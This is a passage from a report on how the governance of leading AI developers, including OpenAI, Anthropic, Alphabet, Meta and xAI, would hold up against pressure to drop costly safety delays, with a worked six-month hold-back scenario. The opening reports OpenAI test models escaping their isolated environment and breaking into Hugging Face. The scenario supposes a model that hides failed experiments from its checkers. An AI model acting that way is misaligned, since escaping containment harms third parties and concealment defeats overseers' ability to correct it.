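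An incident that summer raised doubts about how much the committee knows. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Roughly 700 AI agents took part. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

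The committee is overseeing the investigation, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The power to halt releases does little to prevent a model from causing harm during testing unless the committee hears about the tests in time.

In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing of its Astra model because the model might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and has since released Astra. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay for safety, but there is no public evidence that the committee ordered it.

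### OpenAI against the six tests

A shareholder who sued OpenAI over a safety delay would have an even weaker case than one who sued Anthropic, because OpenAI's charter forbids directors from putting shareholders' financial interests first in safety decisions. While OpenAI remains private, shareholders who want more caution would still need to own about 2% of the company to enforce the directors' balancing duty. The attorneys general are better placed to sue, since they need no stock and can point to specific written terms.

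An activist could buy every ordinary share and still have no right to choose a director. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the Foundation's right to appoint directors is exclusive but its right to remove them is not. Other shareholders might therefore be able to remove a cautious director, though the Foundation would choose the replacement.

A buyer would need the OpenAI Foundation's consent, and California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consented. The nonprofit's board rejected Musk's offer in 2025, before it had these written terms. A friendly buyer would have a better chance if the directors believed a sale would serve the mission.

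OpenAI's structure looks weakest on control of board seats. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation considered replacing the company's directors for neglecting safety, nearly everyone voting would be judging their own conduct.

The attorneys general required OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director besides Kolter who sits only on the Foundation's board. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano has the technical knowledge to challenge managers' claims about a model. But OpenAI added him without replacing any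 of the nine shared directors, who can easily outvote him and Kolter on the full board.

The Foundation also can't protect the company from pressure that doesn't depend on voting power. Microsoft's job offer helped OpenAI's staff defeat the board in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft still has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. But Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply computing power, so OpenAI can turn to other suppliers.

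OpenAI may be more vulnerable to investors than Anthropic because it still needs to raise money privately. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion after demand fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A long delay for safety reasons would be harder to explain to investors who were already hesitating.

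OpenAI can also change its own safety policies without the attorneys general's consent. Its Preparedness Framework calls for stopping development of a model that reaches a critical level of danger. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer document omits that commitment and applies mostly to models released outside the company. Under SB 53, OpenAI can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the newer framework, so its legal exposure is tied to the narrower set of promises.

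OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was also out of date. The company had promised to add safeguards for critical models before it built one, but had not done so when it decided that Astra might qualify. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a careful project that is close to building AGI. That pledge is harder to abandon quietly because the California agreement requires the company to publish the charter.

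### Is this firmer than PBC status?

The strongest argument for OpenAI's structure is that a public official can enforce specific terms, while an ordinary PBC has only a loose balancing duty that only shareholders can enforce. If OpenAI's managers released a model after the committee had ordered them to stop, an attorney general could sue over a clear breach. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

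However, the Foundation's leaders may never want to stop anything if doing so would be expensive. Aprill said that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Several also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, the chairman of both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors appointed in July lead companies that are OpenAI customers. California requires shared directors to take yearly training on their separate duties, but OpenAI's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

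The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict. If delaying a release lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, a $190 billion stake would lose $19 billion. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year after March 2026, so the loss would equal about 19 years of spending at $1 billion a year. It also has a warrant, which entitles it to more stock if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Directors who sincerely want to fund medical research could see a profitable release as part of the mission.

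The Foundation may also lack the staff to challenge the company. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone specifically to oversee the business, although the company must supply the resources the Foundation reasonably needs. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

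The legal terms are still firmer than PBC status alone. They would help most if managers defied the committee or tried to remove its powers, and least if the committee approved a dangerous model because it lacked information or didn't want to object. The Foundation could reduce its financial conflict of interest by selling some ordinary shares, since it would keep control through its Class N stock. It could also hire its own technical staff and replace some of the shared directors.

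### OpenAI's planned listing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. The company said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out while it was private (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Later that month, Altman was reportedly willing to wait for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

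In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would be ready to do so in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By December 1, the company expected to go public in the first half of 2027.

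The prospectus is still confidential, so the public can't yet see what voting rights new investors would get. The main protections should survive a listing. The Foundation keeps its power to appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and the California agreement has no clause that ends it when the company lists. Removing the safety rule from OpenAI's charter would break that agreement. The committee's approval right is less certain to survive because it depends on an unpublished contract. Investors and the attorneys general should look for that contract in the prospectus, along with any new right for shareholders to remove directors.

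OpenAI's IPO preparations may already be affecting its priorities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a report that OpenAI wants employees to focus on short-term revenue growth instead of expanding its user base. This suggests that investors can influence a developer before they buy its shares, though it doesn't mean OpenAI has weakened any safety test.

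### Alphabet and DeepMind

At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If they vote together, they can block any activist's board candidate and any takeover. Alphabet is also profitable enough to withstand a long delay to one model. It probably has the greatest freedom of any leading developer to make a costly safety decision, but no outside guardian can force it to.

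When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board as part of the sale. They later spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing.

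DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. Google already owned it and was paying for its researchers and computers, and DeepMind had lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year. In 2023, Google merged it with another research group to form Google DeepMind. Its head, Demis Hassabis, can still argue for caution inside Google, but Alphabet's leaders can overrule him. A laboratory that wants lasting independence needs to secure it before being sold, in a contract that someone other than the parent company can enforce.

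### Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes but owns roughly 13% of its stock. In February 2025 Meta published a safety framework that promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company couldn't reduce. Zuckerberg could keep that promise even if every other shareholder objected, but the outside investors who have supported proposals for more oversight of Meta's AI also couldn't stop him from abandoning it.

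Elon Musk has even more control at SpaceX, which acquired his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Before SpaceX filed to list its shares, he owned around 42% of the company and had about 79% of the votes. xAI had already given up its PBC status in 2024, so the merger did not remove that protection. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies require shareholders to own at least 3% of the stock before suing on the company's behalf, a stake that would be worth $30 billion at a company valued at $1 trillion.

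One safety advantage of founder control is that investors know they can't win and may not bother to fight. A founder who believed a model was dangerous could stop it the same day, without persuading a trust or a committee. But the same person decides whether the danger is real, how much a delay may cost and when it should end. Musk has warned about AI's dangers for more than a decade, and Meta has published a specific promise to stop, but neither the warnings nor the promise gives outsiders the power to force a stop.

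### Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence

Less is public about two smaller companies that former OpenAI leaders founded. Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 as a PBC. It raised $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation. The Information reported that Murati's vote on the board outweighs all the other directors' votes combined, and that the founding team's shares carry 100 times the usual votes.

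If that report is correct, investors could not make Murati release a model. They could still refuse to invest more, and rivals could hire her staff. Two of her co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company said it would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect its work from "short-term commercial pressures". It has no customers to lose if it delays a release, so it can wait as long as its investors' money lasts. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. Sutskever reportedly turned down a takeover offer from Meta that year, but Meta then hired his co-founder Daniel Gross.

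Safe Superintelligence has not published governance terms that would show who could make it keep its promise. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. That may be a good reason, but his comments also suggest that the plan depends largely on his judgment.

### How the developers compare

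The table shows how well each developer could resist the six kinds of pressure to drop a costly safety commitment. "Strong" means the pressure would probably fail, and "weak" means it could plausibly succeed. In the last column, "weak" means the company's leaders could drop most of their safety promises without anyone else's consent.

| Developer | Lawsuits | Shareholder votes | Takeover bids | Control of board seats | Pressure that needs no vote | Its own change of mind |
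|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | Strong while the founders agree | Strong | Mixed: the trust and the founders each choose three directors, and the seventh could decide | Weak: large computing bills and staff paid in stock | Weak: the board need only consult the trust on its safety policy |
| OpenAI | Strong: the charter puts the mission first on safety | Strong: investors can't choose directors | Strong: the Foundation must consent | Mixed: the Foundation chooses everyone, but most of its directors sit on both boards | Weak: needs new funding and depends on key staff | Mixed: safety policies are easy to change, but the attorneys general can defend the main structure |
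| Alphabet | Strong if directors give a business reason | Strong: founders have just over half of the votes | Strong | Depends on the founders | Fairly strong: high profits | Weak |
| Meta | Strong if directors give a business reason | Strong: Zuckerberg has about 61% | Strong | Depends on Zuckerberg | Fairly strong: high profits | Weak |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Strong if directors give a business reason | Strong: Musk had about 79% before the listing plans | Strong | Depends on Musk | Mixed: other businesses help pay, but AI needs heavy investment | Weak |
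| Thinking Machines | Probably strong: it is a PBC | Probably strong: Murati reportedly has control | Probably strong | Depends on Murati | Weak: needs funding and has lost co-founders | Weak |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown: it refused Meta in 2025, but its terms are private | Unknown | Mixed: no customers to lose, but it relies on investors | Weak on the public evidence |

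## Worked example: holding back a leading model for six months

Suppose Anthropic's board decides on January 4, 2027, to hold back a finished model until early July. Testers have found that it can do much of the company's research unsupervised and sometimes hides failed experiments from the people checking it. A rival releases a comparable model the same week. The scenario is invented, but the financial figures and voting rules are real.

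The safety concern is realistic. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, Rijo reports. In this example, the directors are choosing to wait. The policy wouldn't require a delay, because a rival already has a comparable model and hasn't shown that its risks are under control.

### Lost sales

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges. Earlier press figures of $16.8 billion and 11% were too low. Two quarters at the revenue Nolan reported would bring in $33.9 billion.

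By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing. (The amended filing's figure of $146.6 billion includes a credit line.) The company kept about $117 billion from the stock sales, for a total of roughly $248 billion. Anthropic's computing obligations for the year after September 30 are $70.7 billion, or about $35.4 billion for six months.

| Case | Lost sales | Revenue left | Computing obligations minus revenue | Lost sales as a share of cash |
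|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | – | $33.9 billion | $1.4 billion | – |
| Low: 5% | $1.7 billion | $32.2 billion | $3.1 billion | 0.7% |
| Middle: 20% | $6.8 billion | $27.1 billion | $8.2 billion | 2.7% |
| High: 40% | $13.6 billion | $20.3 billion | $15.0 billion | 5.5% |

Anthropic could afford any of these. With no revenue for six months, it could pay its whole computing bill and still have about $213 billion left before salaries and other costs. But if its costs didn't fall, losing more than 15% of sales would wipe out its adjusted operating profit.

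Some costs would probably fall. The company spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter. If customers bought less and the company gave up half of that capacity, it would save about $5 billion over six months, which would offset most of the loss in the middle case.

On the other hand, the table is based on sales staying flat without the delay, although they grew about 47% in the third quarter. If sales would otherwise have kept growing that fast, and the delay stopped all growth, the loss would be about $28 billion, twice the high case, which the company could still afford.

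The middle case seems the most reasonable guess, since the older models would stay on sale. The outcome would depend heavily on the roughly 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million a year. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo's account of the filing. They could spend any further increase with the rival without canceling anything. Anthropic might cut prices to keep them, though price cuts and discounts already cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

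This leaves out the research that the new model would have done inside the company. If the board also restricts internal use, which the test results would justify, Anthropic falls behind on the model after this one too.

### The share price

Anthropic's shares closed at $91.88 on December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The company has about 13.4 billion shares outstanding. The employee in the table is hypothetical and has 10,000 shares, including some she has yet to receive.

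| | December 4 | After a 10% fall | After a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $91.88 | $82.69 | $64.32 |
| Market value | $1.23 trillion | $1.11 trillion | $0.86 trillion |
| Employee's 10,000 shares | $918,800 | $826,900 | $643,200 |

A 10% fall would barely stand out, since the stock gained 11% on December 4 alone. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that it fell around 12% on November 24, to 34% below its $115 peak, and that the cause was not immediately clear. Employees have therefore already seen a drop as large as the worse case, though the 34% is measured from a peak that lasted only a few hours.

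A 30% fall would take $369 billion off the company's market value, about 27 times the lost sales in the high case. Investors would only sell at that price if they thought Anthropic had lost its place among the leading developers, or that it would hold back another model. Employees would lose money, but the company wouldn't lose the $369 billion, and it has no urgent need to sell more stock.

Suppose 6,000 of the employee's shares have not yet vested. To hire her, a rival would have to replace about $551,000 of stock before the fall in the share price, but only $386,000 after it, so the delay makes it easier to poach her.

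### First week

The board has to announce the delay almost at once. Employees who know about it can't lawfully sell shares until it is public, and up to 303 million shares become free to trade on January 5, according to the schedule in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

Shareholders can sell, complain or sue. A suit over how the board balanced profit and public benefit would probably fail. People who bought in the public offering could instead claim that the company misled them in the prospectus. Their damages would depend on how far the price falls below $83, so they would get 31 cents a share after a 10% fall and $18.68 after a 30% fall. For all 1.127 billion shares in the offering, damages after a 30% fall would be about $21 billion, more than the high case for lost sales. But the buyers would still need to find an important false statement, and the company warned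 about decisions like this one in the prospectus.

A bidder can't do anything useful yet because the founders control the general vote. Suppliers keep collecting payments. Investors may also be more patient than usual at first. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to ask for patience during its first years on the market while it spent billions.

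Employees need the most attention. OpenAI's board lost its employees' support within days in 2023 because it wouldn't explain itself. Anthropic's board should show employees the test results before rivals try to recruit them, and say which tests the model must pass before release. Promising a release date would be a mistake, because missing it in July would look like a second delay. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can help by backing the decision publicly, and the founders can help by showing that they agree with each other.

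### First quarter

Up to 706 million more shares become free to trade on January 19 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion follow on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its annual results, probably in February or March. That is one and a half times the number sold in the public offering. The extra supply could lower the share price even if nobody cared about the delay, but critics would still blame the delay.

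By then the rival's model has been on sale for weeks. Customers are testing it, and recruiters trying to hire Anthropic's staff can cite the company's lower share price. Google might be able to withhold its remaining financing, and SpaceXAI could soon give notice that it will stop supplying computing capacity. Anthropic has enough cash to do without Google's money for now. Losing the capacity would matter less than usual, since Anthropic has one fewer large model to serve.

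The board can offer retention grants and cut prices on older models. Its best option is probably a limited release to a few vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That brings in some revenue and produces more safety evidence. It also gives managers an easy way to end the delay gradually, by adding customers every week until the release is barely limited.

### The fourth month, when the delay would most likely end early

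The delay is most at risk in late April or early May, when Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The directors then have an actual figure for lost sales instead of an estimate, and two months of the delay remain. A rival's model has also been in use since January, perhaps without any visible disaster.

At this point, the directors could end the delay without anyone overruling them. They can decide that the remaining tests are less important than they thought, or that holding back the model protects nobody while a similar one is on sale. Either argument could be correct, so outsiders would find it hard to tell a sensible revision from a retreat from the commitment.

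If the founders' three directors wanted to end the delay and the trust's three objected, the seventh director would decide. It would help if the board had written down its release conditions in January and agreed to give the trustees the evidence for any change. The board could still repeal those conditions, but it would have to do so openly, and the trustees would know what it had promised.

### First annual meeting

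Nasdaq's rules would let Anthropic hold its first annual meeting as late as December 2027, months after the delay ends. Suppose it chooses June instead, and an activist nominates three board candidates who want the model released immediately.

The activist loses if the founders stay united. The founders' special share and their Class A shares, about 1.7 billion of 7.7 billion, together give them roughly 61% of the general vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. A heavy protest vote would still embarrass the directors and might unsettle employees.

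The activist's best chance is a deadlock among the founders. Both the activist and any bidder would therefore do better to spend the spring talking to the founders than to the pension funds.

### First year

The model goes on sale in July. By January 2028 everyone can see whether the customers came back, and the board can compare what it gave up by waiting with what the extra tests found. If the tests uncovered a serious flaw that engineers fixed, the directors have their best argument for waiting next time. If the tests found nothing, the delay may still have been right, but it will be hard to convince employees who lost money that it was.

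All the trustees' terms will have come up for renewal. Zinner reports that the trustees decide on renewals themselves and need only notify the board's nominating committee. Founders who disliked the trust's part in the delay therefore couldn't simply dismiss a trustee, but they could object to the trust's next choice for the seventh board seat.

A second delay would be harder to afford because the computing obligations rise steeply from October 2027 and would use up spare cash much faster.

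### The board releases the model instead

Now suppose the board reads the same test results on January 4 and votes 4–3 to release the model. The founders' three directors and the seventh director vote in favor, and the trust's three vote against. The majority relies heavily on the argument that the rival's model has already created the danger. In that case, Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report. The trustees refuse, but the board releases the model anyway.

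| Who could stop it | How | How fast | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive, Dario Amodei | Order managers to stop | Within hours | The test results, which he already has |
| Safety researchers | Object together, warn the trustees or regulators, or resign | Days | The test results, which they produced |
| The trust's three directors | Win over a fourth director | One board meeting | The results and the launch date, before the vote |
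| The trustees | Press the seventh director, or replace their own three | Days to weeks | The same, plus advice from independent experts |
| Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Ask a Delaware court to block the release | Weeks at best | What the board read and discussed, which usually takes a separate legal demand to find out |
| California's attorney general | Seek fines under SB 53 | Months | Proof that Anthropic broke its legal compliance framework, a separate document from the policy |

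The people who can act fastest either chose the release or work for those who did. Everyone independent of management acts more slowly and depends on someone else for information. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, so a warning from inside the company is probably the trustees' best chance of learning about a problem that managers have played down.

Replacing the trust's own three directors would achieve nothing, because they already voted no, and the trust can't remove the seventh director by itself. In October, Bilanz described the trust as able to stop company decisions, but here the trust could only try to persuade someone else to stop the decision.

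An empty seventh seat wouldn't help the trust either. The vote would be 3–3, and if the new charter keeps the tie-breaking rule that loops found in the old one, Amodei would break the tie.

A board that wanted to release the model could consult the trust and rewrite the policy first, so it would probably not break it. The release would then comply with the new version, and shareholders would have no broken promise to sue over.

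Anthropic could still withdraw the model after a week if the seventh director changed sides, because it sells access to models that run on computers it controls. This wouldn't be possible if the model had been published for download. Withdrawal wouldn't undo any harm from that week, or stop the model from working on its own successor inside the company.

### Changing one fact at a time

If only two members remain in the Founder LLC on January 4, the special share disappears 90 days later, in early April, just before the delay is most likely to fail anyway. The other shareholders could then elect three new directors in June. The trust would keep its three seats, and its opinion would carry more weight.

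Control would also become cheaper. Amazon's and Google's shares don't vote on general matters, so a buyer would need only half of the Class A stock, about 29% of the company. At $64.32 a share, that would cost roughly $249 billion before any premium. The buyer would get the three general seats but would still have to win over the seventh director to end the delay.

Suppose Anthropic had $20 billion in cash instead of $248 billion. In the high case, the six-month gap between revenue and computing obligations is $15 billion, and salaries would use up much of the rest. The board would have to start raising money in the first quarter, and investors would ask when the model was coming out before they offered any. The delay would probably end in February or March, even though every director and trustee would still be in place. A cash shortage does more damage than losing the founders' votes because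 it takes effect sooner and no voting rule can block it.

OpenAI's charter would require the directors to leave the table of lost sales out of a safety decision, so the delay would be more secure in the fourth month. In the reversed case, OpenAI's safety committee could halt the release the same day if it knew about the test results, and an attorney general could sue if managers ignored the committee. The committee might still agree with the board that a rival's model had changed the risk.

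**An ordinary company with one vote per share.** The directors could still announce the delay in January if they gave a business reason, such as the lawsuits that would follow an accident, but maintaining it would be much harder. The founders would have about 13% of the votes, while Amazon and Google together would have 28%. An activist with 1% of the stock could threaten a June proxy contest, and the board would probably settle in the spring by adding a director or two who wanted an earlier release.

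A buyer could also take advantage of the lower share price. After a 30% fall, an offer 40% above the market price would be about $90 a share, less than the stock was worth before the delay. Very few companies could make a $1.2 trillion offer, and competition authorities might block the ones that could. But shareholders who had just lost 30% would want the board to consider the offer, and the directors would have to explain why waiting for the safety tests was worth more to those shareholders than the premium.
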